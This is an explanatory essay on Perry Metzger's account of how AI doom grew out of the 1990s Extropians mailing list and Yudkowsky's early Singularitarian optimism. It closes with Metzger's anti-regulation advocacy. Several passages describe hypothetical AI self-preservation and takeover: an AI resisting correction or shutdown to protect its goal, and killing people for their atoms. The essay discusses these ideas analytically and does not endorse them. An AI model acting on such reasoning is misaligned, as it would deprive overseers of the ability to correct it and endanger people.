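# Perry Metzger's account of the Extropians and the origins of AI doom

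## The Extropians and the mailing list that Metzger founded

Perry Metzger, an American computer security specialist, holds that AI doom grew out of the earlier optimism of the Singularitarians, who in the 1990s wanted to help create greater-than-human intelligence. AI doom is the view that superhuman AI will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless people stop its development or make it safe. Metzger speaks from firsthand experience, since in 1991 he started the Extropians list, an email discussion list where many Singularitarians met. He has since chaired Alliance for the Future, a group that opposes what it calls panic about AI.

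The reliability of Metzger's account depends on what the list was like and which of its years he saw firsthand.

### Who the Extropians were

The Extropians were transhumanists, who believed that people should use technology to exceed human biological limits. Most were also libertarians. Max More, a philosopher, and Tom Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The title was a made-up word for the opposite of entropy, the tendency of physical systems to run down. According to *The Subculture*, a chapter of *The Genesis Book*, a history of Bitcoin's forerunners, by 1990 the community had grown from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, and More and Morrow set up the Extropy Institute with the futurist FM-2030 as third founder.

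The Observer (1995) put the Extropians on a cover that March and described their T-shirts, greeting ("Upward and Outward!"), special handshake and adopted names. Max More had changed his name from Max O'Connor, and another member went by Simon! D Levy. The reporter said they read a mixture of Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, Nietzsche, chaos theory, comic books and science fiction. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) ran a version of the piece on 1 April.

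Their hopes were more coherent than the handshakes suggest. They hoped nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, would one day repair any tissue, so it made sense to sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. They expected faster computers to lead to better minds, whether improved human ones or artificial ones, and free markets to pay for it all if governments didn't interfere. Neural's *Extropy n.2*, a catalogue entry for a 1993 issue of the magazine, lists 47 pages that cover much of this range: the roboticist Hans Moravec on "Pigs in cyberspace", J. Storrs Hall on nanocomputers, More on transforming oneself by technology, and the programmer Hal Finney on electronic cash as a protection for privacy. Finney acted on these ideas. He later became the first person to receive a Bitcoin transaction, and in August 2014,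 as CryptoCoinsNews reported, the Alcor Life Extension Foundation froze his body.

Not everyone on the list accepted its politics. In July 1996 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel told the others that it was unwise to tie high technology and freedom to one political persuasion and exclude the rest (*Re: The Extropian Principles*). *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) was less friendly, describing a California-centred group that wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments in the process. Goertzel was writing as a critic, but his description does not seem unfair when compared with the Extropians' own posts from those years.

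The Extropians used "Singularity" to mean a predicted point at which intelligence greater than human changes the world faster than people can foresee. The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge had popularized the idea, and some on the list expected the event soon. In October 1997 Dan Clemmensen described himself there as the most radical believer because he had predicted in May 1996 that a Singularity would occur within ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and later the best-known proponent of AI doom, disagreed. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, thought he had come across as the more radical of the two, and added that both of them believed it could happen "any time now".

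Mark Plus, another Extropian with an adopted name, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991, the year the list began, for anyone who accepted the concept of a Singularity. It later came to mean someone who thinks the Singularity is possible and desirable and works to bring it about. Metzger's thesis depends on this narrower sense. Many Extropians believed in some sort of Singularity, but far fewer set out to cause it, and Metzger's 1997 writing suggests he was not one of those who did.

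### Metzger's years on the list

There is no serious doubt that Metzger founded the list, although by 2001 some of its members did not know this. One of them, Jim Fehlinger, had heard from friends in New York about a man who intended to live forever and talked about it the way other people talk about buying a car. In May of that year, after posting to the list for some months, Fehlinger (2001) recounted in *Diminishing degrees of separation* that he had looked the man up in the archive, found one rather rude message, and only later discovered that this Perry Metzger had started the list. Fehlinger wrote that if Metzger had told him so at dinner, he would have taken him for a nut case.

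More (2001) confirmed in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation* that "Yes, Perry started the Extropians list", and pointed to the entry for 1991 in the Extropy Institute's own history. More was the institute's president and had known the movement from its first day, so he is an excellent source. He also remembered Metzger as "an incredibly prolific poster" who had eventually gone "cold turkey", had apparently made plenty of money since, and had not visited for a while. The blog post *Perry Metzger's Undiminished Capacity* (2004) also mentions his prolific posting on Usenet and mailing lists "in legendary times".

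More gave no date for the departure, and Metzger gave only a rough one. On 31 March 1997, in *Is "Extropian Greed" an oxymoron?*, Metzger (1997) told the list that he had unsubscribed "many years ago" because he was spending more time talking than doing, and that he had recently rejoined "just for the heck of it", taking the digest. The list was then no more than six years old, so "many years" puts his exit in the first half of the 1990s, probably nearer the beginning than the end. Two days later, in *disappointing responses*, Metzger (1997) said he had left after Tim May, a retired physicist and fellow libertarian, gave him the speech that begins "if you're so smart, why aren't you rich". He said he had taken it to heart and set about repairing his finances instead of posting to the net all day.

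Metzger stayed on the Cypherpunks list, whose members promoted cryptography as a defence of privacy, until October 1996. In *Swan song*, Metzger (1996) quit the list after "four or five years", complained of the noise, and announced a replacement that he would run very tightly.

His second spell with the Extropians lasted at least from late March to 13 September 1997. The messages don't show how long he kept reading after that, because a digest subscriber appears in them only when he posts. Fehlinger's first search of the archive by author found only one of the at least five messages Metzger sent in 1997.

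One public archive of the list runs from 1996 to 2003. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a March 2026 post introducing a searchable copy, counts about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or around 45 a day. The successor list, extropy-chat, was then added to the copy, bringing the total to 256,000 messages over twenty years. Very little is available from before 1996. Fehlinger had heard that the early members were promised anonymity outside the list, so opening the older messages would break an implied contract. He passed this on as hearsay, but it would explain the gap. Some traces survive elsewhere, such as *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)* (Wilson, 1994), a June 1994 message that forwarded figures on the list's traffic to the Cypherpunks, with a joke to "Tim", presumably May, that the list had gone quiet since he left.

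Metzger knew the list best in its first years, for which there is no public record to check his account against, and he is mostly absent from the record that begins later. Yudkowsky was a subscriber by 28 November 1996, about four months before Metzger returned, and the archive shows both men on the Extropians list only in the spring and summer of 1997. Metzger may well be right about how Yudkowsky first appeared there, or what the list argued about in 2000, but he would have to have read the messages later, heard about them from friends or followed the list without posting.

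Yudkowsky, for his part, did not know who had founded the Extropy Institute or how. In *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), posted in September 1999, he asked the list where he could find out.

Others draw a similar line from the Extropians to the current dispute over AI, so the broad lineage does not depend only on Metzger's account. *The AI Doomers*, a November 2025 episode of the podcast *The Last Invention*, goes back to the same forum with the help of Natasha Vita-More, an early participant, and the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) calls the list the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism and names More, Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Yudkowsky as very influential members in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Metzger was not posting during most of those years.

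### What Metzger believed in 1997

Metzger comes across as blunt in the posts from his return. He thought that too many Extropians failed to live by the ideals they professed. They praised wealth but were short of money. They wanted to live for centuries and would try an obscure drug for the sake of it, yet they would not give up a high-fat diet, though he thought that doing so would have helped them far more. He had turned vegan for his health before he heard of the movement. He wrote that a "disturbingly large number" of them were "altruists preaching selfishness", a phrase he borrowed from the anonymous essay that had started the row.

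In May a newcomer asked what an Extropian could actually do. Metzger (1997), in *Practical Extropianism*, suggested diet and exercise, cryonics as an insurance policy, getting rich, and politics. His own political contribution was to give a couple of hours' earnings to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Beyond that, he said, technology could not do much for anyone yet.

At the end of the month, Metzger (1997) ranked staying "healthy and conscious" indefinitely as his first priority and building up resources as his second. Participation in the Extropian movement was so far down the list that he gave it no number. He called himself an objectivist, a follower of Ayn Rand's philosophy of rational self-interest, though "not a high church objectivist". He allowed that he might one day find a way to save the world, but wrote that "its worth saving only if I personally need it saved",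 or if there was a profit in it. In September, Metzger (1997) wrote in capitals in *Extropian views* that he had no obligation to other people that he had not freely accepted, although he said he often helped them when he felt like it.

Metzger distrusted people who organised their lives around rescuing humanity long before any of them organised around AI risk. Readers should allow for that distrust, though it doesn't make his history wrong. In 1997 he still expected a transhuman future, but he wrote that the "final slide" into it had not yet begun and that there was little to do about it from day to day.

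Yudkowsky had made nearly the same complaint about the list a few months earlier. In *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote to someone whom *Fortune* had interviewed about nanotechnology, explaining that he was writing himself because "the concept of actually DOING something is apparently foreign to these people". But while Metzger wanted the Extropians to look after their money and their arteries, Yudkowsky wanted action on technologies for enhancing intelligence, which he thought far more powerful than nanotechnology alone.

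### Dangerous AI on the list

Maxwell Tabarrok, who went through the archive in June 2023, was constantly surprised by how much of the modern discourse on AI and existential risk the Extropians had already covered in 1996. The messages support this for one large part of that discourse, the argument over what is now called an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself and each improvement makes the next one easier.

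In September 1996 a member argued that a superintelligence built partly out of computers would differ in kind from a person or a company. People and companies can do little that is useful to augment themselves, the member wrote, but such a machine could understand and reprogram itself, and so would be very open to improvement. In *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, Robin Hanson, then at Caltech and later a prominent economist, asked why a superintelligence would understand itself any better than humans understand themselves, and why that understanding, if it had it, should lead to much improvement. These are still good questions, and there is now some evidence about them. One veteran of the list, commenting under *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, wrote that self-improving AI was hypothetical then, and that there are now examples which at least technically qualify.

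In 1998 Hanson pressed further by inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept of the Singularity, because he thought that talk about it ranged too widely to test anything. According to his account in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, thirteen of them commented, Vinge replied, and the argument then moved to the Extropians list, where anyone could join in from 6 to 20 September.

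In a September 2000 thread titled "Why would AI want to be friendly?", list members discussed whether a self-improving machine would leave anyone alive. J. R. Molloy suggested that an AI might destroy all human life, and that it might then be better to work out how to contain or forestall it before anyone built one. Eugene Leitl, a frequent poster who doubted that programmers would succeed, took up Yudkowsky's plan for avoiding that outcome. As Leitl understood it, Yudkowsky refused to breed an AI with evolutionary algorithms, which produce programs by variation and selection, because the result was very unlikely to be friendly to humans. He planned instead to set the starting conditions so carefully that the AI would grow along a controlled path into a stable state, which it would hold by getting there first, through extremely fast feedback.

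Leitl agreed about evolution but doubted that explicit human programming could work. In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Leitl (2000) wrote that there was "every reason to presume" that no superintelligence would come from it. The only route he could see to robust AI was to copy biology, either by reproducing the brain's development in a machine or by breeding an AI. Together, the two messages suggest a bleak conclusion, that the method that might work would probably produce an AI that was not friendly.

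This was about two decades before legislatures took up AI doom. It fits Metzger's thesis a little awkwardly, since the gloomier argument comes from a critic of the Singularitarian plan and not from a disappointed believer in it. Because it dates from 2000, when Yudkowsky's ideas were already at the centre of the discussion, it doesn't prove that the list had the whole of today's debate in 1996.

Some members disliked a different feature of such schemes, the single winner. They thought humanity was more likely to come through the Singularity in decent shape if a large community of near equals brought it about and kept one another in check.

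Metzger also assumed many competitors when he argued the matter with Yudkowsky in an archived exchange from January 2004 on SL4, a list Yudkowsky had founded to discuss the Singularity. Yudkowsky held that natural selection needs a long list of conditions, including frequent death, substantial variation and many generations, and that intelligence shapes things vastly faster. In *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, Metzger (2004) answered that limited resources and several competing actors able to pass on their characteristics were enough. He argued that slight advantages would add up like compound interest, and that companies and investment strategies evolve without genes. He expected future beings to design their descendants, but thought selection would still act on the results. He assumed that frequent death would continue, "especially when less prepared entities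 meet more prepared ones".

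## From hastening the Singularity to fearing it

Yudkowsky once argued on the Extropians list that a superintelligence would be good simply because it was intelligent. He had dropped that belief by the time he argued with Metzger about natural selection in 2004. Metzger's account of where AI doom came from depends on that change of mind. Podchaser, a podcast directory, lists Metzger's interview on the Theo Jaffee Podcast, which opens with how he got into extropianism, but no transcript has surfaced. Nor has any post on X or on his Substack, Diminished Capacity, in which he describes the young Yudkowsky. His account can therefore be compared with the archive only in outline. In that outline, Yudkowsky joined the list young, the Singularitarians wanted to bring on the Singularity, and AI doom grew out of their optimism.

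The outline is at least specific enough to test. It would be much harder to check whether "doomerism" is simply an outgrowth of science fiction, a question in the blurb for *AI-pocalypse Now?* (2023) from The Dynamist, another podcast on which Metzger appeared.

Metzger is right about Yudkowsky's youth. Yudkowsky was 17 in November 1996 and already posting to the list. Max More, interviewed for *The AI Doomers*, remembers "Elie" as 15 or 16 when they met. More recalls that he posted in the middle of the night because his parents could not know he was on an email list, and that he visited More in California in Orthodox Jewish dress. More may have the age slightly low. In June 1999 Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, wrote that he had somehow got the impression that the list began in 1996. He would hardly have believed that if he had been reading it before then. Another member, Harvey Newstrom,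 had just told him that nobody archived the early days, and he was appalled.

Metzger had left well before 1996, so he probably first came across Yudkowsky when he rejoined in 1997. At that time, Yudkowsky was extremely optimistic about superintelligence.

### The argument for speed

Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity" opens with a calculation. Computing speed doubles about every two years. If AIs do the research and run on the computers they improve, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. The doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, when computing speed would in theory become infinite. The calculation holds only if every doubling takes the same amount of thought, and Hanson questioned assumptions of this kind on the list.

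He estimated that computers would match the raw power of a human brain in 2021, and added that he would like to do it sooner. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile piece on his 2025 book, describes 2021 as his confident date for the Singularity and says he later moved it to 2025. The essay is more casual about the year, but he did want to hurry, because about 150,000 people were dying every day and he thought a superintelligence could stop the deaths.

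Yudkowsky did not claim to know the meaning of life, so his "interim" goal was to build minds that could work it out, as soon as possible. In November 1996, Tim Freeman, who had followed a link from the list to Yudkowsky's web pages, told him that speed was the wrong interim goal. Yudkowsky (1996) shared the exchange with the list in *Interim purpose*.

That December, Yudkowsky (1996) explained in *Re: Singularity-worship* why he expected superintelligences, which he called "Powers", to leave people alive. If human lives have an objective meaning, he reasoned, the Powers will know it and act accordingly. If they do not, then "ethically speaking" he did not care whether people got "ground up for spare atoms". He believed that lives do have meaning, so he concluded that "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off". He also warned against building in anything like Isaac Asimov's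 Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that stop robots from harming people, because they could backfire badly.

Yudkowsky acknowledged a weak point in the argument. He said that whether the Powers would be ethical depended on whether a meaning they found could override the goals already built into them. He thought it probably could, but nearly everything he later feared follows from assuming that it can't.

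In September 1997 he was still suggesting that people who feared being wiped out by their successors were at root xenophobic, perhaps because of science fiction and the Borg, the machine-like conquerors in *Star Trek*. Eric Watt Forste (1997), in *Re: Singularity: Generation gap*, replied that he had been robbed at knifepoint and had a gun held to his head, and that such experiences can teach a person that some parts of the world really are out to get him. Metzger's last message in the archive is from two weeks earlier.

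### An institute to bring it on

Yudkowsky then made more detailed plans. *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS* (Yudkowsky, 1998) offered "educated guesses" about life after the Singularity, based on a much longer design document called "Coding a Transhuman AI". In April 1999 he set up a separate mailing list for people who wanted to help.

The charter for that list is the best evidence for Metzger's description of the Singularitarians. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, wrote that they wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He called the Extropians list more or less the new list's "original parent". He had heard three complaints about the Extropians list: too little talk about what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. He therefore planned to approve each member personally. He thought the movement had more brains than money, so he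 expected to relax the standards for "any random millionaire" who thought they might be interested.

He also barred members from discussing philosophy, ethics or morality, apart from brief mentions, or whether a future was desirable in principle. He said anyone who wanted to talk about such things could go back to the Extropians. Two years later, Yudkowsky had moved so far from this position that he was writing at book length about how to give an AI good goals.

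In September 1999, Yudkowsky asked the Extropians how their institute and the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, had begun. He wanted to know how many people had started them, where the first funders came from, what volunteers did and what the charters said. He wrote that he was sure readers could guess why he was asking, but that they should not take it as a promise. In July 2000, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It planned to start an intelligence explosion by building a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve its own code.

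A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten says the institute was founded to speed up the Singularity because Yudkowsky was convinced that nanotechnology would otherwise kill everyone. The commenter calls this the "gray goo apocalypse", an accident in which tiny self-copying machines consume everything. The passage quoted in support is instead about the "virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" of a technology powerful enough to destroy the planet, but it does support the main point. Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010 and wrote that he "would really, really like" the Singularity to come first. A second passage gives a best guess that the AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, which is very close to his latest date for nanotechnology.

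Yudkowsky already believed that a new technology would probably destroy the world within about ten years. He was optimistic about AI because he saw it as the way to prevent this.

One recollection seems to conflict with the institute's founding aim of hastening the Singularity. In *A Response to Yudkowsky and Soares's AGI Safety Book from an Early AGI Developer*, danans summarises an essay by someone who worked at Webmind, an AI company of the time. The essayist, apparently Webmind co-founder Ben Goertzel, recalls that Yudkowsky visited in 2000 and tried to persuade the developers to slow down and concentrate on safety and ethics. He was writing twenty-five years later, but the memory could well be accurate, since by September 2000, about two months after the institute was founded, Leitl was criticising Yudkowsky's plan for keeping an AI friendly.

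### How goals became the problem

Yudkowsky described the change himself in a series of essays in 2008. In *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalled how long he had taken to consider that the dangers of a technology might outweigh its benefits. In "That Tiny Note of Discord" he described his first doubt. He still thought that a superintelligence would find out what was right and do it, but he could not be certain, so it seemed prudent to have a plan in case it did not. He began to work on this backup plan. Having one made it less painful to doubt the original plan, and over the next few years he stopped believing in the original altogether.

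The backup plan became "Creating Friendly AI", which the institute published in 2001. In it, Yudkowsky argued that people were wrong to expect an AI to resent its makers or crave power, because those traits are products of human evolution and nobody would build them into an AI. But kindness is also a product of human evolution, so the designers would have to supply it.

Yudkowsky's design treated the programmers' statements as evidence about what the AI's goal should be, rather than as a list of fixed commands. An AI that takes its present goal as final has a reason to resist any correction, since changing the goal would make it less likely to be achieved. Under Yudkowsky's design, if the programmers said they had made a mistake, the AI would treat that as new evidence and have a reason to correct itself. He was quite hopeful that this could work, and the book does not predict doom.

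By his account in "My Naturalistic Awakening", he finally broke with the old view when he started to think of an AI as an optimization process, something that steers the world towards particular outcomes. On this view, more intelligence makes such a process better at predicting what will happen and finding plans that work, but does not by itself change which outcomes it steers towards. The AI could know everything about human morality and use the knowledge only to predict what humans will do. Whatever its goal, it will probably find matter and energy useful, and it will do better if nobody switches it off, so it could kill people without hating them.

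Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had also been on the Extropians list, later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

Yudkowsky still expected an intelligence explosion, and he still expected the first AI to go through it to determine everything that happened afterwards. In 1996 these beliefs were reasons to hurry, because he assumed that the AI would be good and would soon be able to help everyone. Once he stopped assuming that it would be good, the same beliefs became frightening, because they implied that people would get only one try at making a good one.

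The case for haste depends heavily on the premise that a superintelligence is certain to be benevolent. At 150,000 deaths a day, delaying a benevolent superintelligence by a year would mean about 55 million deaths it could have prevented. If its benevolence is certain, the delay achieves nothing in return. But suppose that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, about six billion people in 2000. Then a year's delay is worth it if it raises the chance of getting the goals right by a single percentage point.

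The belief in one decisive AI is clearest in the "Sysop" (system operator) that Yudkowsky proposed in these years, a single friendly superintelligence that would run the world's matter much as an operating system runs a computer, and prevent anyone from harming anyone else. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a summary of a blogger's account of the proposal, raises the charge that the Sysop and Yudkowsky's later belief in AI doom have the same "absolutist" roots. This is a weak source, but the charge seems fair as a description of how the two positions are structured, since in both, whoever builds the first superintelligence settles the future for everybody. Metzger rejected this idea in 2004, when he argued that there would be many competing actors.

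### From worry to doom

If this is right, an intelligent AI will not automatically have good goals. Predicting AI doom, where "everyone will probably die", also requires believing that the people building AI will fail to give it such goals, and in 2001 Yudkowsky thought he could succeed.

For years Yudkowsky was both enthusiastic and worried about advanced AI, a period that accounts of his life tend to leave out. *The AI Doomers* plays a talk, "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion", in which he praises the prospect of an AI that rewrites its own code. It dates the talk to around 2001 or 2002, before he "changed his mind", but he gave it at Stanford in May 2006, when he had been working on Friendly AI for more than five years. As late as 2010, according to DT Next, he introduced the founders of DeepMind, then a London start-up trying to build advanced AI, to the investor Peter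 Thiel, who became its first major backer.

The New Statesman (2025) gives a better account, in three stages. First came ecstasy about superhuman intelligence, then the view that a malign AI was possible but that people could align it with human values, and only "lately" the belief in doom.

His second change of mind had more to do with events than with philosophy. "Creating Friendly AI" assumed that programmers would design an AI's goals. The systems that succeeded are neural networks, which developers train on enormous amounts of data. Nobody writes their goals or can reliably identify them after training. Companies were also building AI much faster than researchers were learning to control it. In an early 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast (*Full Transcript*), Yudkowsky said he thought he was hearing "the last winds start to blow". He conceded that the system then in the news could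 not end the world alone, but he expected some of the money pouring blindly into AI to accomplish something eventually.

In a later recording used in *The AI Doomers*, Yudkowsky explains that a superintelligence would kill people without particularly wanting them dead, because the universe it likes best uses "all the atoms" for something other than running humans. He already had the idea of people as spare atoms in 1996, but said then that if life had no objective meaning, he would not care whether this happened.

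"Optimism turned into doom" accurately describes how his feelings about AI changed, but it is a bit misleading about why. He gave up a particular claim about morality between about 2000 and 2003, while he still expected a Singularity soon, so he did not simply lose his nerve when it failed to arrive on schedule. Giving up that claim left him with a problem, and much later he lost hope that anyone would solve it.

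### Whose turn it was

Metzger attributes the change to the Singularitarians, and the archive gives some support for a shift that went beyond Yudkowsky. The Singularity Institute changed its purpose along with its founder, and its supporters mostly stayed. But plenty of Extropians had never shared Yudkowsky's early eagerness to hasten the Singularity. In the "Singularity-worship" thread of December 1996, someone told him that "There is no heaven, there will be no Singularity." Yudkowsky replied that nobody could accuse him of lying idle, and pointed to his web page on enhancing intelligence with current technology. Others had doubts or fears without first being disappointed. Freeman had doubts about speed in 1996, Forste in 1997 defended the fear of being wiped out, and Molloy and Leitl saw the danger in 2000.

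Carl Feynman, an engineer who has known Yudkowsky since the 1990s, also came to see AI as a threat. In 2025 he told the podcast *Doom Debates* that building AI of general human ability would probably lead to human extinction. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists both men, along with More, among the people Hanson invited to comment on the Singularity in 1998. At least two people from the old circle therefore hold this view, but that does not show that Feynman ever wanted to hasten the Singularity or that he changed his mind for the same reasons as Yudkowsky.

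Some younger people who were never on the list have changed their views in a similar way. One of the two campaigners interviewed in *The AI Doomers*, apparently Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety start-up, says he was an accelerationist, someone who wants AI as fast as possible, from about 16 to 19. He compares it to an emo phase and says Yudkowsky had one too. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, was first interested in new forms of city government. He still calls himself a techno-optimist and favours nuclear power and supersonic passenger jets, but he makes an exception for superintelligence. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster, points out that many other experts are also very concerned about misaligned AI; not all of their reasons depend on his personal history.

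Not every Extropian followed Yudkowsky. More says in *The AI Doomers* that he saw very early on that an AI might compete with people, and that his answer was to merge with it and become "something posthuman". In January 2026 Mindplex reported that More, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg had met Yudkowsky online to debate possible AI futures. Giulio Prisco, who met More through the list in the late 1990s, has if anything moved in the opposite direction from Yudkowsky. He writes in the notes to Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More* that he used to find the Extropians' timetables unrealistically optimistic, but that the current progress in AI has made him far more hopeful.

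## How Metzger uses the history against the AI safety movement

Metzger is another Extropian who has stayed hopeful about AI, and since 2023 he has argued publicly that the alarm about it is a mistake. In August 2023 he appeared with Jon Askonas, a politics professor, on The Dynamist, which advertised a discussion of whether there was "a concerted PR effort to frame the conversation" and how doomerism was affecting the debate over regulation. The show introduced Metzger as chief executive of a "stealth" AI start-up, one that keeps its plans quiet, so he presumably has money at stake. On a libertarian talk show, he has argued that AI will benefit mankind immensely and that the apocalyptic warnings are misplaced.

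Metzger discussed the history at greater length in May 2024, when Jaffee interviewed him for an hour and three quarters on the *Theo Jaffee Podcast*. The chapter titles give the topics but not Metzger's answers. About the first 38 minutes cover the Extropians, Yudkowsky and related matters, including six minutes on "Why Eliezer became a doomer" and nine on "Is singularitarianism eschatology?", meaning a doctrine about the end of the world like those of some religions. They then spent nearly half an hour on whether nanotechnology and AI are dangerous, and the rest on Metzger's lobbying group, China and what governments should do. The history leads up to his case against regulation, which also rests on other arguments.

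One of the early chapters mentions "Baptists and bootleggers". The economist Bruce Yandle coined this phrase for laws that have both sincere and self-interested supporters, as when Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers wanted it because they would sell more. Opponents of AI regulation often cast the doomers as the Baptists and large AI companies that want fewer competitors as the bootleggers. If Metzger uses the phrase this way, he thinks the doomers are sincere, and his history explains how they came to their beliefs.

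### Alliance for the Future

The lobbying group is Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit. A March 2026 copy of its *About Us* page still lists Metzger as chairman. The other board members are Askonas and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the effective accelerationism movement. Brian Chau, the former executive director, appears under "Alumni", and the page names no replacement. It still describes the group as new and gives little indication of how much lobbying the group does now.

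Alliance for the Future's manifesto, which seems to date from early 2024, is the group's statement and not Metzger's own. The group wants the law to punish harmful acts and leave the technology alone. It argues that fraud should be illegal whatever tools the criminal uses, but that nobody punishes every C++ programmer because one used it to commit fraud. It opposes new agencies and licences because established companies could use them to shut out newcomers. It also wants more open-source models, partly because outsiders can then find and fix their flaws, and it warns that restricting models with both civilian and military uses would lead to American deaths.

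The group argues that licensing AI would be like licensing statistics, since AI is a set of methods that almost every company will use. This argument works well against a law that covers all of AI, but much less well against one about the largest systems. The manifesto distinguishes methods that one engineer could write in a night from billion-dollar models such as ChatGPT, and a regulator could do the same. The group's proposal to punish bad acts would work only if a person commits the act and enough people survive to hold a trial. Its examples of child pornography, identity theft and fraud meet those conditions, but the group offers no argument about whether a superintelligence could escape human control.

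The manifesto does not mention the Extropians. It places the Alliance's opponents among the "techno-nihilists" of every age, who see only the dangers of a technology, and mentions people who wanted to stop electricity, cars and vaccines. This is hard to reconcile with Metzger's account, in which the doomers began as some of the most enthusiastic technologists alive. Soares, for one, still wants more nuclear power, as the Alliance does. The manifesto also quotes Peter Thiel approvingly on the need to fight for technology in politics, although according to *The AI Doomers* he once helped fund Yudkowsky's institute.

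### From the history to the policy

Metzger's argument is spread over interviews and posts. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. The Singularitarians of the 1990s believed that the arrival of superhuman AI would decide humanity's future, and they wanted to bring it on.
2. Today's AI doomers inherited this belief, but now they dread the event.
3. The belief is closer to religious prophecy than to a forecast based on how AI works.
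4. Nothing that people have learned since then gives the belief independent support.
5. AI will be an immense boon, and the apocalyptic warnings are misplaced.
6. Lawmakers should therefore not restrict AI because of those warnings.

The first two steps are Metzger's historical thesis, the fifth is his stated view of AI, and he chairs a group that campaigns for the last. The comparison with prophecy is a guess based on Jaffee's question about eschatology, and Metzger may have answered it more cautiously. His recorded statements don't include the claim that nothing has since supported the belief. Readers have to supply it, because without it someone could accept the whole history and still think the doomers turned out to be right.

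Metzger's clearest statement of what the doomers get wrong about AI is still the one from 2004, when he told Yudkowsky to expect many competing actors and slight advantages that add up over time. If he is right, no single AI decides the outcome, and people have time to notice mistakes and correct them. That would suit the Alliance's policy of waiting for harm and punishing it. His picture is a good objection to the idea of one decisive AI, but not a very comforting one, because he also expected the less prepared to go on dying when they met the more prepared, and in a world of competing superhuman machines, humans would be the less prepared.

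The step from the Singularitarians to "today's AI doomers" also needs care, because it is not obvious who the doomers are. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay critical of the movement's tactics, describes its trouble keeping a name. The movement gave up "AI safety" for "AI alignment", then lost that name to outsiders too. Yudkowsky tried "AI Notkilleveryoneism", which did not catch on, and opponents coined "AI Doomers". Many people who work on AI safety do not expect doom at all. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a critic of the doomers, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, and promises in the subtitle of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) to explain the difference. A history of how Yudkowsky's circle came to expect extinction explains little about an engineer who tests chatbots for security flaws.

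Metzger's critics say he also gets the doomers' present views wrong. In December 2024, an anonymous user proposed a note on one of his X posts, saying there was no evidence that Yudkowsky or other doomers had ever made the claims Metzger attributed to them (Birdwatch Archive, 2024). The archive does not include the post, so the note shows little more than that someone disputed it.

### What an origin can prove

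Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Kepler looked for harmonies in the planets partly for mystical reasons, but his laws of planetary motion are still correct. Yudkowsky's argument that intelligence does not guarantee good goals would be just as good or bad if someone else had thought of it first.

The origins of an argument matter more when people cannot check it for themselves and have to decide whom to trust, as most voters and legislators do. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026), a software engineer, accuses the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, of incubating "salvation stories" and abusive experiments, among other things. He thinks this past matters because people from that community are now asking the public to trust them about AI. That seems reasonable, as far as it goes. If someone predicted in the 1990s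 that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, it is fair to question the dates in his other predictions.

The history can also help in judging how much weight to give the number of people who believe in AI doom. A thousand people saying that AI will probably kill everyone is striking agreement if each worked it out separately, but it is closer to one repeated opinion if they all got it from Yudkowsky's essays and never examined it. This is the best use of Metzger's history I can think of, though he is not on record as putting it this way.

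Public debate often mixes the two questions. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander accused Pinker of making personal attacks on people who worry about AI. According to Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker denied it and said he had mainly offered reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. Both men assumed that reasons, not personal attacks, should count.

Some critics of AI doom don't rely on the history. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded the AI company Mechanize, and their critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), the founders complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text to answer, and, as their title suggests, that its stories can't be tested. One reader replied that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated the demand for empirical evidence alone. The founders'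 complaint concerns a question missing from Metzger's argument, whether anything supports the belief in AI doom now, and it doesn't depend on the history of the Extropians.

### Where else the worry came from

The worry is much older than the Extropians list. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Yudkowsky's later fear about the goals of AI is recognisably the same as Wiener's.

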